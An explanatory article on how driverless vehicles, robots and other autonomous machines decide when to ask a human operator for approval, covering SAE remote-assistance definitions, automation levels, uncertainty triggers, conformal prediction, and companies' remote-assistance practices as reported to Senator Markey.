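# Human approval of uncertain actions in autonomous vehicles, mining trucks and farm machinery

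## What does it mean for a person to approve a machine's uncertain action?

Under human approval of uncertain actions, a driverless vehicle or other mobile machine drives itself until it meets something its software cannot settle. Then it stops or slows, sends a person a question or a proposed plan, and waits for the answer. Robotaxi and trucking companies, mines and makers of farm machinery all use some version of this. The person who answers is usually called a remote assistant at road companies, a controller at mines and a reviewer at farm companies; "operator" covers all of them. Other machines never send such requests, and a person has to watch them and step in unprompted.

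Suppose a driverless van comes up behind a lorry parked in its lane on a two-way street. The only way past is over the centre line, into the oncoming lane. The van stops, sends a control room its camera pictures with the proposed path drawn on them, and waits for approval. The operator looks at the pictures and says yes, and the van pulls out.

### Five roles

In that case the operator approved a plan. Small changes to the design would have given her a different job, though people often describe all of these jobs as keeping a human in the loop.

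| Role | What the operator does about the lorry | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | Tells the van whether the lorry is parked or only waiting in traffic | The van stays where it is |
| Approving a plan | Says yes or no to the path that the van proposes | The van stays where it is |
| Vetoing within a time limit | Has, say, ten seconds to say no | The van crosses the line |
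| Overriding an action under way | Watches the van cross, and stops it if a cyclist appears | The van keeps going |
| Driving remotely | Steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance | Nobody is driving, and the van needs some automatic way to stop |

The right-hand column matters most. An operator may be silent because she agrees, because she is busy with another vehicle, or because the link has dropped. In all three cases, the van stays behind the lorry under approval but moves into the oncoming lane under veto. Writers on automation call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception", and the choice between them depends largely on which mistake would be worse. On a quiet street, a needless wait delays the van by a few minutes and annoys the drivers behind, so approval is the natural choice. If the van had stopped on a railway crossing, waiting for approval would be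 the dangerous option.

Even answering a factual question can work as permission, although the operator doesn't agree to any action, because the answer can decide whether the vehicle moves. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been investigating one such case. According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", which led the car to drive past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

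Approving a plan has nearly the opposite weakness, because a single approval covers several facts. The operator who lets the van cross the line accepts that the lorry will not pull out, that the far lane is clear and will stay so, that the law allows the manoeuvre, and that nobody is about to step out from in front of the lorry. She may have checked one of these and assumed the rest.

### Where assisting ends and driving begins

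The usual vocabulary for vehicles on public roads comes from J3016, a voluntary engineering standard. Its April 2021 version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines remote assistance and remote driving. In an interview published as SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, called the subject one of the thorniest it tackled.

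Both definitions depend on the term "dynamic driving task", which means the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, preparing and carrying out responses, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, even if only within set conditions.

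SAE International defines remote driving as "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task by a remote driver. The definition also covers the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. In remote assistance, a distant person gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS still performs the complete dynamic driving task. In one of the standard's two examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In the other, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and a person supplies a new path around them.

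Wendling explained the difference with almost the same case as the parked lorry, in which a vehicle must cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked one. It is remote driving if someone in the operations centre steers the vehicle past with a joystick, and remote assistance if that person sends instructions and the vehicle does the passing itself. She put the first vehicle at Level 3 and the second at Level 4 on the standard's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the ADS drives but relies on a person who is ready to take over, while at Level 4 it must be able to reach a safe stop with no help. The standard seems a little looser than the interview, since one of its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself at the roadside and then goes back to its yard under a remote driver. On this reading, a vehicle's level is lowered by dependence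 on a person to get to safety, not by remote driving alone.

The boundary between assisting and driving is unclear when an operator draws a path around roadworks. Manoeuvre planning belongs to the dynamic driving task, and drawing a path is close to planning a manoeuvre. SAE International still counts her as an assistant, because the automated driving system drives the path and deals with whatever it meets on the way. So whether she is assisting or driving depends on what the software does with her path. "Advice" is a fair word if the vehicle tests the path and can refuse it, but hard to defend if the vehicle follows the path whatever happens. An outsider cannot tell which is the case by watching her work, because her screen and mouse clicks might look the same in both.

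Overriding is also hard to classify as remote assistance. J3016 describes a parking feature that moves a car into a space while its owner stands outside, holding down a button on the key fob and watching for obstacles. If a dog runs into the way, she lets go and the car stops. The standard classes her as a remote driver, though she never touches a steering wheel, because she is completing the work of watching and responding. (An override usually requires the person to act, but here the car stops unless she keeps holding the button.) BSI (2023), the British standards body's adaptation of the J3016 definition, goes further and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, which would seem to rule out emergency braking from a distance.

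A practical reason to keep the roles apart is that they require different kinds of attention. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which it illustrates with a person who notices a telephone ringing without having watched it beforehand. Answering questions and approving plans require receptivity, while overriding requires monitoring because no alert comes first. Vetoing falls awkwardly between the two, since the person receives an alert but must be free to respond before time runs out.

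The remaining term is the minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. At Level 4 the ADS must be able to reach it without human help. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may pull off the carriageway or stop in its lane, so the remaining risk may not be small. The operator does not replace the vehicle's own emergency responses. Wendling said that even a Level 3 vehicle cannot sensibly hand over to a person when there are only seconds to act, and must manage those situations itself. Approval suits problems that can wait a while, such as a parked lorry.

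The standard defines this vocabulary for roads open to the public, so it doesn't cover haul trucks on a mine's private roads or tractors in a field. The same distinctions apply to them well enough, though.

### Approval and veto on the 1978 scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked these arrangements in ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes how the two engineers wanted some of the benefit of fully autonomous machines, which were then out of reach. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, and suggests one. Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. From level 7 upward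 the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it reports afterwards.

Most people know the scale from a condensed list in a later paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 5 of that list, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". A revised version of the 1978 scale on PetroWiki, an online reference for petroleum engineers, is nearly the same: the computer chooses an action and "performs it if human approves". The wording for veto changed more. In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the condensed list, it allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The older wording requires the designer to leave enough time, while the newer wording specifies only that the time is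 limited, so a two-second window would satisfy it.

At level 6, the computer tells a person in time to stop an action. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that this implies the person is following the computer as it acts and has some means of stopping it. The 1978 table lists functions such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it, but not stopping it. A veto therefore needs a way to halt the machine and a person with attention to spare at the right moment, not just an approval button with a countdown.

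They also recovered the title of the original table, which refers to "a single elemental decisive step", so the scale was for one decision at a time. The van in the invented case works at level 5 when it crosses the centre line and at level 7 or above for nearly everything else it does that day, so calling the whole van "level 5" would tell a reader very little. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were meant to counter a popular belief that a system is either automated or not. Critics have faulted the levels for giving no design guidance, but they were never meant to provide it.

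Johnson and colleagues raise a sharper objection to the order of the levels. A computer that only offers options ranks low, but they ask whether the computer or the person holds the power when the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what was left out. The same question applies to approval, because the van's software determines when the operator is asked, which path is proposed and which pictures are sent. An operator who sees one camera view and one path has less control than the word "approves" suggests.

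Parasuraman and colleagues addressed part of the problem by splitting automation into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. One system can have a different level of each. This split describes the five roles more clearly. The van's cameras and other sensors always acquire information. An operator who says whether the lorry is parked supplies a missing piece of analysis. Approval and veto both involve her in the decision, but if she does nothing, the van waits under approval and proceeds under veto. Overriding lets her interrupt the action, while remote driving gives her the decision, the action and much of the analysis. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, the job of approving vans' lane crossings did not exist until vans could nearly manage on their own.

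### The layers around the operator

No company relies on the operator alone. Details differ a good deal between companies, but the usual arrangement has six layers.

1. **The machine's own check.** The software compares the situation with what its developers have cleared it to handle. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, gives the name "triggers" to the conditions that exceed this, in a best practice published as AVSC (2023).
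2. **The request.** The vehicle sends a question or a plan, with pictures of the scene.
3. **The operator.** A person looks and answers. At Waymo, for instance, the agent can also rewind the camera feeds, according to Waymo's *Fleet response*.
4. **The machine's check of the answer.** The shuttle company May Mobility told a US senator in March 2026 that its vehicles can reject, adjust or delay what the operator suggests.
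5. **The safe stop.** If no answer comes, or no answer works, the vehicle seeks a minimal risk condition. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives pulling off the freeway as an example.
6. **Staff on the ground.** Someone goes out and moves the vehicle by hand.

The order is not strict. The van had already stopped before it sent its request, and Waymo says its cars keep working on the problem while they wait, often solving it before help arrives.

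The fourth layer is easy to overrate. A vehicle can readily reject a path that runs too close to a wall, because its sensors measure the wall. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer about the fact that prompted the question, because its software could not settle that fact. If an operator tells a vehicle that a bus's signals are off, the vehicle may have little evidence to check her answer against.

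The layers make the vehicle safer only if three assumptions hold. The first is that the machine requests help when it should. It sends a request only if the software registers uncertainty, so when the software is wrong but confident, the operator never gets a chance to help. Engineers can lower the threshold for requests, but then the machine stops for dust and shadows and the operator's queue grows.

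The person must also answer well, which means looking at the right thing, understanding what the machine will do in response, and rejecting a bad plan even after a long run of good ones. Experiments on consent to automated proposals give some reason to doubt that people do this reliably.

The layers must also not fail for the same reason. Suppose one proposed crossing in a hundred is unsafe and the operator lets one unsafe proposal in ten through. Then one proposal in a thousand ends in an unsafe crossing, a tenfold reduction, provided that one in ten is her error rate on the unsafe proposals and not her average over all of them. If a proposal is unsafe because low sun has washed out the camera image, she is judging it from the same washed-out image, and her error rate could be far worse than one in ten.

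## How does a machine decide when to ask?

The van behind the parked lorry asked for approval because its developers had not cleared it to cross a centre line alone. An engineer can specify that condition in advance. It is harder to make a vehicle ask when its software may have misread the scene, because the same software has to detect the possible error.

### What sets off a request

Hand-written rules are the simplest trigger. A rule might make the vehicle ask when something has blocked its lane for a set time, when its cameras detect an object that fits no known category, or when its planned path would break a traffic law. May Mobility told the US senator that its staff can suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes, where the choice "may take it outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". The robotaxi company Motional gave unusual traffic controls at a pickup point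 as an example of a situation that needs help. These situations change as the software improves. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, though these shares don't show how many requests there were in total.

Researchers also write rules for when a machine should hand over control. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a project that collects training data for a driving model, uses three conditions labelled follow, collision and restart. Any one of them hands control to an expert for a fixed number of video frames. Rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

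Low confidence is a more general trigger. A classifier, the part of the software that labels objects, gives each possible label a score, such as 0.7 for "bag" and 0.3 for "rock". The vehicle requests human approval when the highest score falls below a threshold.

Engineers can also run several models, or one model several times, and have the vehicle ask when the results disagree. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a planner that produces several candidate paths for each camera frame. It measures how widely the paths spread within one frame and how far the average path shifts from one frame to the next. It combines the two into a score between 0 and 1 and requests human input at the first frame where the score passes a threshold. *LUNA-AD* (2026) samples a language model repeatedly for a driving decision and has a second model rate each answer. The model that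 writes the final recommendation is instructed not to reveal those ratings, so a person reading the recommendation would not see them.

The remaining trigger is an input unlike the training data. Confidence is a poor way to detect one, because a classifier must divide its scores among the labels it has and can still give a high score to an object that was not in its training data. *VLAConf* (2026), a method for robots, therefore measures how closely a situation resembles successful demonstrations separately from how likely the task is to succeed, which it learns from real outcomes. Familiarity and safety can differ, since a purple lorry is unfamiliar but harmless and a cyclist beside a turning lorry is a familiar danger.

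Waymo says its cars also ask when more context might help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", so a request doesn't always mean that the software is uncertain. None of the letters that seven companies sent to the senator gives a numerical threshold for asking, which leaves outsiders unable to tell how cautious each company is.

### Noise and inexperience

*Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a study of how vehicles could show their confidence to pedestrians, describes two main sources of uncertainty, noise in the data and imperfections in the models. Engineers call uncertainty from noise or ambiguity "aleatoric" and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge "epistemic". The difference affects how much a person can help. If fog makes it unclear whether a shape is a bin or a child, a remote operator sees the same fog, so the vehicle may do better to wait or creep forward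 for a clearer view. If the vehicle has stopped for a carnival float because its training included none, the operator will recognise the float at once.

An ordinary probability does not show whether a model is unsure because it lacks experience or because the picture is ambiguous. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses an earlier method that treats the model's raw scores, before the software scales them to add up to one, as amounts of evidence. If there are *K* possible answers, and answer *k* has evidence α*ₖ*, the measure of missing knowledge is *K* divided by the sum of (α*ₖ* + 1). If the evidence is 2 for "bag" and 2 for "rock", the measure is 2/6, or 0.33. If the evidence is 50 for each, it is 2/102, or about 0.02. The probabilities are fifty-fifty both times, but the low evidence in the first case suggests inexperience, while the high evidence in the second suggests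 an ambiguous picture. The measure is still the network's own estimate and can be wrong.

One scenario in SAFe-Copilot shows why the source of the uncertainty matters. Sun glare had washed out the forward camera, and the software deferred to the driver, who was braking. The driver was inside the car and could look through the windscreen, which a remote operator cannot do.

### When is a question worth its cost?

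Suppose the vehicle can either act alone or ask. Let *p* be the probability that acting alone is wrong, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of asking, and *h* the probability that the operator gets the answer wrong. Acting alone costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c* every time, plus *hL* on average for the operator's mistakes. The vehicle should ask when

*pL* > *c* + *hL*, which is the same as *p* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

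The table shows this calculation for an error that costs 10,000, first with a cheap question and a careful operator, then with a more expensive question and a less careful operator. In the last three rows, the vehicle has a 2% chance of being wrong.

| | *c* = 5, *h* = 0.01 | *c* = 50, *h* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for asking | 0.01 + 0.0005 = 0.0105 | 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.035 |
| Average cost of asking | 105 | 350 |
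| Average cost of acting alone at *p* = 0.02 | 200 | 200 |
| Better choice | Ask | Act alone |

The operator's error rate makes up most of the threshold in both columns. Multiplying *c*, the burden of asking, by ten raises the threshold by only 0.0045, while the extra two points of operator error raise it by 0.02. When errors are very serious, the operator's accuracy matters far more than *c*. But *c* still matters because it includes the delay to everyone behind the vehicle and the operator's time, which becomes scarce when many vehicles ask at once.

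The rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule does not account for operator error, so *h* is zero and the machine rejects when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. With the figures in the first column, that threshold is 0.0005. A designer who assumed a perfect operator would have the vehicle ask at risks between 0.0005 and 0.0105, where an operator who errs 1% of the time does worse than the machine.

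Treating *h* as one number is also crude, because people are better at some questions than at others. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, tries to fix this by training the system on examples that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, so that it learns to hand over cases where the expert is likely to do better. For example, a vehicle might have a 5% chance of being wrong in each of two scenes, with *L* at 10,000 and *c* at 5. At some roadworks, the operator errs 1% of the time, so the threshold is 0.0105 and the vehicle should ask. In heavy glare, she errs 8% of the time, so the threshold is 0.0805 and the rule favours acting alone, with an average loss of 500. Staying put would be better if its loss were only 50, but the two-way rule leaves out waiting, which is often the best choice for a stationary vehicle.

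Learning where experts are reliable takes a lot of data. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that standard training for systems that choose among several experts requires querying every expert on every example. With three operators and 10,000 scenes, that would mean 30,000 queries. The paper's method queries only some of the experts for each example, and under favourable assumptions the number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. Operators' reliability can also change over time, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses. An operator who errs 1% of the time at nine in the morning may err more often late in a night shift, and a threshold that engineers set from the morning figure would then be too low.

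### Calibration and missed questions

The rule also assumes that *p* is accurate. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is wrong in about one in a hundred of the cases where it reports a 1% chance of error. An overconfident system that reports 0.1% when the real figure is 5% lets errors through, because it acts alone at an average cost of 500 when asking would have cost 105. An underconfident system that reports 5% when the real figure is 0.1% wastes people's time by asking, at a cost of 105, when acting alone would have cost 10 on average.

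Software that is well calibrated on average can still fail to ask when it should. For example, it might report a 1% chance of error in each of 1,000 scenes and be wrong in ten of them. It is perfectly calibrated over those scenes, and it never asks, because 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.0105. But if all ten errors fall among the 20 scenes with low sun ahead, the real chance of error in those scenes is one in two, and the vehicle still drives on without asking.

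Each of those ten errors is a missed question if the scene was hazardous, because the software was wrong but confident and no request reached the operator. Better operators cannot reduce this part of the risk. Missed questions also don't appear in the company's records of requests, so an auditor could review every session without finding one. In the Austin school bus case, the robotaxi did ask, so investigators could read the question and the answer. If its software had confidently taken the bus for an ordinary lorry, there would have been no exchange to read. To find missed questions, a company has to look at crashes, near misses, complaints, and recordings that it samples whether or not the vehicle asked for help.

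Improving the software's accuracy doesn't necessarily improve its calibration. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested models that interpret images and text together, both general and driving-specific, on clean and degraded images. No model did consistently well on accuracy, calibration and giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, and some gains in accuracy didn't make the models' confidence more reliable. A company that updates its driving software therefore needs to recheck its thresholds, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

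A confidence score may also measure the wrong part of the software. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions by two models, including DiffusionDrive, which plans a path from camera images. DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its collisions, and the second model, SparseDrive, before 95.8%. A trigger based only on unrecognised objects would probably not have requested help in most of these cases, because the model had found the object and then erred in deciding how to respond. The analysis counted every detection the planner used, however weak, so some may have had low confidence. Most of these crashes also happened too fast for a remote person to help, but the same kind of planning error could affect slower decisions.

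Some designers are trying to pass information about uncertainty from one part of the software to the next. *SUPER-AD* (2025) argues that a planner usually cannot tell when perception is uncertain, and gives the planner a map of where the software's reading of the road is uncertain.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that offers a guarantee even when the software's confidence is badly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Its language model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, is long out of date, but the procedure works with any model.

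Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". The software adds a fifth option, meaning "something not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, the researchers have collected a calibration set of 400 similar situations and marked the correct option in each. For each situation they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
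4. They choose an acceptable failure rate, say 15%, and sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the 341st score was 0.9, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1.
6. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks. With 0.6 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, both survive and the robot asks which bowl the person meant. With 0.95 for the plastic bowl, it goes ahead.

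Step 4 relies on the new situation coming from the same source as the 400 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 341 is at least 341/401, just over 85%. Whenever it does, the correct option is among those the robot kept. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Poor probabilities raise the cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, the planner still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

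For tasks with several steps, where each action affects what the robot sees next, they calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. They also set a slightly stricter cut-off than in step 4, so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the particular 400 examples they had drawn.

In simulation, KnowNo came closer to its target success rate than the alternatives, over 200 trials for each method and setting. On a real robot in an office kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method, which adds up the model's own probabilities until they reach a target, needed help in 81% of cases to do as well. Without help, the robot was right 62% of the time. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, KnowNo asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The instructions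 were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot would ask less often in ordinary use, but a robot that needs this much help is not yet ready to work alone.

The guarantee covers only the average over many situations, so it could hold overall while the robot failed every time in one rare kind of scene. It also covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee holds only if the software has a correct description of the objects in front of it and the person answers faithfully. Ren and colleagues say future versions should account for human error.

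A tolerable failure rate for a vehicle would be far below 15%, and guaranteeing a lower rate takes more labelled examples. With 400 examples, the lowest failure rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 401. For anything lower, the calculation in step 4 requires a 401st score, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. Guaranteeing a rate of one failure in a million would take 999,999 labelled examples.

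Those examples would also have to come from the conditions that the vehicle will meet. If engineers calibrated a van over a dry summer, its software might give lower probabilities to the right answers in snow, and many new scores would fall beyond the 341st. The correct option would then drop out of the set more than 15% of the time. If a wrong option were left alone in the set, the van would act on it without asking, which is a missed question. Nothing in the method would show that the guarantee no longer held. Researchers have still used conformal prediction beyond language planners. *CPNav* (2026), which applies it to a robot searching for an object in unfamiliar rooms, describes uses in object detection and motion forecasting.

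### Requests for help in recent robots and driving models

INSIGHT compared conformal prediction with a trained detector. Karli and colleagues used a robot arm in a toy kitchen, controlled by a single model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. For each small unit of the model's output, they recorded four measures of uncertainty, including the estimates of noise and missing knowledge described above. They then trained the detector, a small network, to decide at each step whether the robot needed help.

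One version learned from labels in which an expert had marked every step that made no progress. Another learned only from whether the whole attempt succeeded. The table shows how each did on 160 attempts under familiar conditions, judged against the expert's labels, along with a conformal threshold set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

| Method | Requests that were needed | Needed requests that it made |
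|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labelled steps | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| Network trained on outcomes only | 85.3% | 18.5% |
| Conformal threshold | 32.3% | 81.8% |

The conformal threshold stayed within its guaranteed limit on misses, failing to ask in about 18% of the cases that needed approval. But two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary, because the guarantee doesn't limit needless requests. The network trained on outcomes had the opposite problem and hardly ever asked. This matters to vehicle companies because crash records are outcome labels, which are much cheaper to collect than expert judgments of every moment of driving.

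Karli and colleagues then ran another 469 attempts with the objects moved and unfamiliar ones added. They acknowledge that the conformal guarantee no longer applied. The threshold still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance. A change that made the model more confident in its mistakes would instead have caused the threshold to miss more of the steps that needed help.

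*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that can ask a person for two kinds of help. The robot generates ten candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model compare the outcomes with the instruction. The initial list of options always includes "none of the above", and conformal prediction then shortens it. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person what she meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks her to guide the arm by hand and learns from the correction. A van could likewise make one kind of request when it cannot tell which lane the cones close and another when it has no workable path to propose.

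Without calibration, the vision-language model was overconfident and often picked a faulty action when it should have rejected them all. When told to reason step by step first, it tended to ask too often, in some tests nearly every time. The calibrated version reached the 85% target while asking less often. However, Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 examples and tested on 40, and with 40 tests a true rate of 85% could easily be measured as anything from 75% to 95%.

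Yuan and colleagues compared their method with one that asked for help whenever several models disagreed. When the robot placed a cup in a bin, a person had to intervene for 6% of its steps under their method and 16% under the other. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5% and 26%. Models can disagree harmlessly, because there are several good ways to grip a cup. A van's candidate paths might likewise differ over whether to pass the lorry at one metre or one and a half. When a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, the rates were 10% for the cup and 6% for the block. The figures understate the work the new method requires, because each spoken question counted as one step however long it took to answer. They also leave out the effort of watching, which makes constant supervision look easier than it is.

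Training a model to estimate its confidence more accurately can also make it worse at its tasks. *CalVLA* (2026) trained a robot model's confidence on whether its tasks succeeded. The model became better at telling its failures from its successes than several versions without this training, but its average success rate fell. It is unclear whether it distinguished them better than a much simpler detector that uses the model's internal signals. A designer would have to weigh the errors that extra requests for human approval catch against the errors that the weaker model adds.

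Much of a vehicle's uncertainty makes no difference to what it should do. If a shape on the verge could be a bin or a post, and the path is the same either way, the vehicle has no reason to ask. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies this idea in SIGMA, a driving system in which a fast planner on the vehicle can call a slower, more capable one in the cloud. The vehicle simulates what would happen with and without a better answer, and requests help only if the answer would improve its plan and could arrive in time. The helper is a computer, but the same test would suit a human operator. In a driving simulator, SIGMA made fewer needless calls to the cloud and completed more of its trips. So far it has dealt mainly with obstacles that stay still or move predictably. It does not yet model the intentions of other drivers, which a vehicle needs to judge before it pulls out into the oncoming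 lane.

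## What happens when a driverless car or truck asks for help?

Waymo says its robotaxis might contact a remote agent when, for example, the cones at roadworks are set out in an unusual pattern and the software cannot tell which lane they close. Most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who had asked each of them 14 questions. The letters are the companies' own accounts, and several are worded carefully to reveal little, but their descriptions of the main stages match.

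### From the request to the answer

A vehicle doesn't always stop before it asks for help. Motional says its requests typically come from vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly, but a truck at freeway speed cannot easily stop first. Aurora requires that a missing reply not affect the truck's safety. The fallback it mentions is pulling off the freeway, which implies that the truck may still be moving when it asks.

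Waymo says in its letter that the car settles the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. Many of these requests are therefore not strictly requests for approval, since the car can proceed without an answer. This saves time, but it also means that people have reviewed far fewer of the cars' uncertain decisions than the number of requests would suggest. All seven companies withheld that number.

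Software chooses who answers each request. Waymo's agents share a common pool, and the system sends each request to someone certified for that type. The simplest requests are checks on whether a car is occupied or dirty, and the hardest involve proposing a path around an obstacle. A separate US-based group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions and the police. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will, because software assigns the connections. An agent assigned this way has not seen what led to the request, though being able to rewind the camera feeds partly makes up for that.

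A Waymo agent sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its tool shows what the car detects by sight and sound and what it plans to do. A drawing like Waymo's comes from the same software that was unsure, so it will probably omit a road worker whom the software missed, though the camera pictures may show him. An agent who relies mostly on the drawing therefore adds little information that the car didn't already have.

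The agent may tell a Waymo which lane the cones close, which changes its path indirectly. She can also ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In Waymo's example, a car is on a blocked, narrow street, and the agent suggests using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars don't normally use, to make way for a truck. At Motional, she may approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pickup area.

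### The check, the manoeuvre and the record

Before the car acts, its software compares the answer with what its sensors show at that moment. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car delayed taking an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. Waymo says it tests the car's ability to refuse unsafe paths with every software release.

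The check works best in a case like the cyclist's, where the car could detect him and predict where he was going. It would help much less against a wrong answer about the cones, which the car could not interpret.

Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to the pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company blog post, says that agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The manoeuvre she has just advised on may happen with nobody at the centre watching, and she may never learn that an answer was wrong unless a supervisor selects it for review.

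All seven companies log these sessions in some form. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and links the session to their user identity. May Mobility writes every proposal into the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens. Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week. Aurora requires a safety analysis after a crash with a session active. Read literally, that would leave out a crash that happened a minute after the session ended. Motional also uses the path plans that its agents have reviewed as training data, to reduce the need for assistance over time. If the review misses a wrong approval, the software could learn the same mistake.

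Waymo is the only one of the seven to describe an outside audit. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, examined its remote assistance in 2025, including a several-day visit to one site. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its practices follow industry best practice and considered whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo does not report that they measured how often agents answer correctly.

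### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey's office followed up the letters with further questions and published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the letters with that report's figures for one-way latency, the time information takes to travel in one direction between vehicle and operator.

| Company | What remote staff may do | If the link fails or nobody replies | One-way latency |
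|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | Not given |
| May Mobility (shuttles) | Suggest choices, or approve the vehicle's own, outside its pre-approved behaviour | Not stated | Usually 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional (robotaxis) | Approve a proposed plan or suggest another path | The car moves to a safe position or stays in one | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
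| Nuro (driving system for several makers' vehicles) | Give limited, structured input | The vehicle comes to a safe state | 200 ms |
| Tesla (robotaxis) | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it | Not stated | Not given |
| Waymo (robotaxis) | Answer questions, propose lanes or paths | The car drives on to find a place to pull over | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
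| Zoox (robotaxis) | Assess the scene, suggest a path | The car can pull over by itself | Worst case 333 ms |

Six of the seven say that the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, even when remote staff advise it. Only May Mobility and Motional describe the remote staff's work as approving anything. At May Mobility, the ADS must also "validate and approve" whatever a person suggests.

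Markey's office treats the fallbacks in the third column as an admission that a car depends on timely information from a person if it has to pull over when it loses contact. This is only partly right. A car that can reach the roadside alone does not need a person to avoid a crash, though it may well need one to finish its trip. But the stopped car can endanger or obstruct other people.

The office has better evidence on how vehicles check the advice they receive. Every company told the office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cited a robotaxi in Austin that passed a school bus after receiving a wrong answer.

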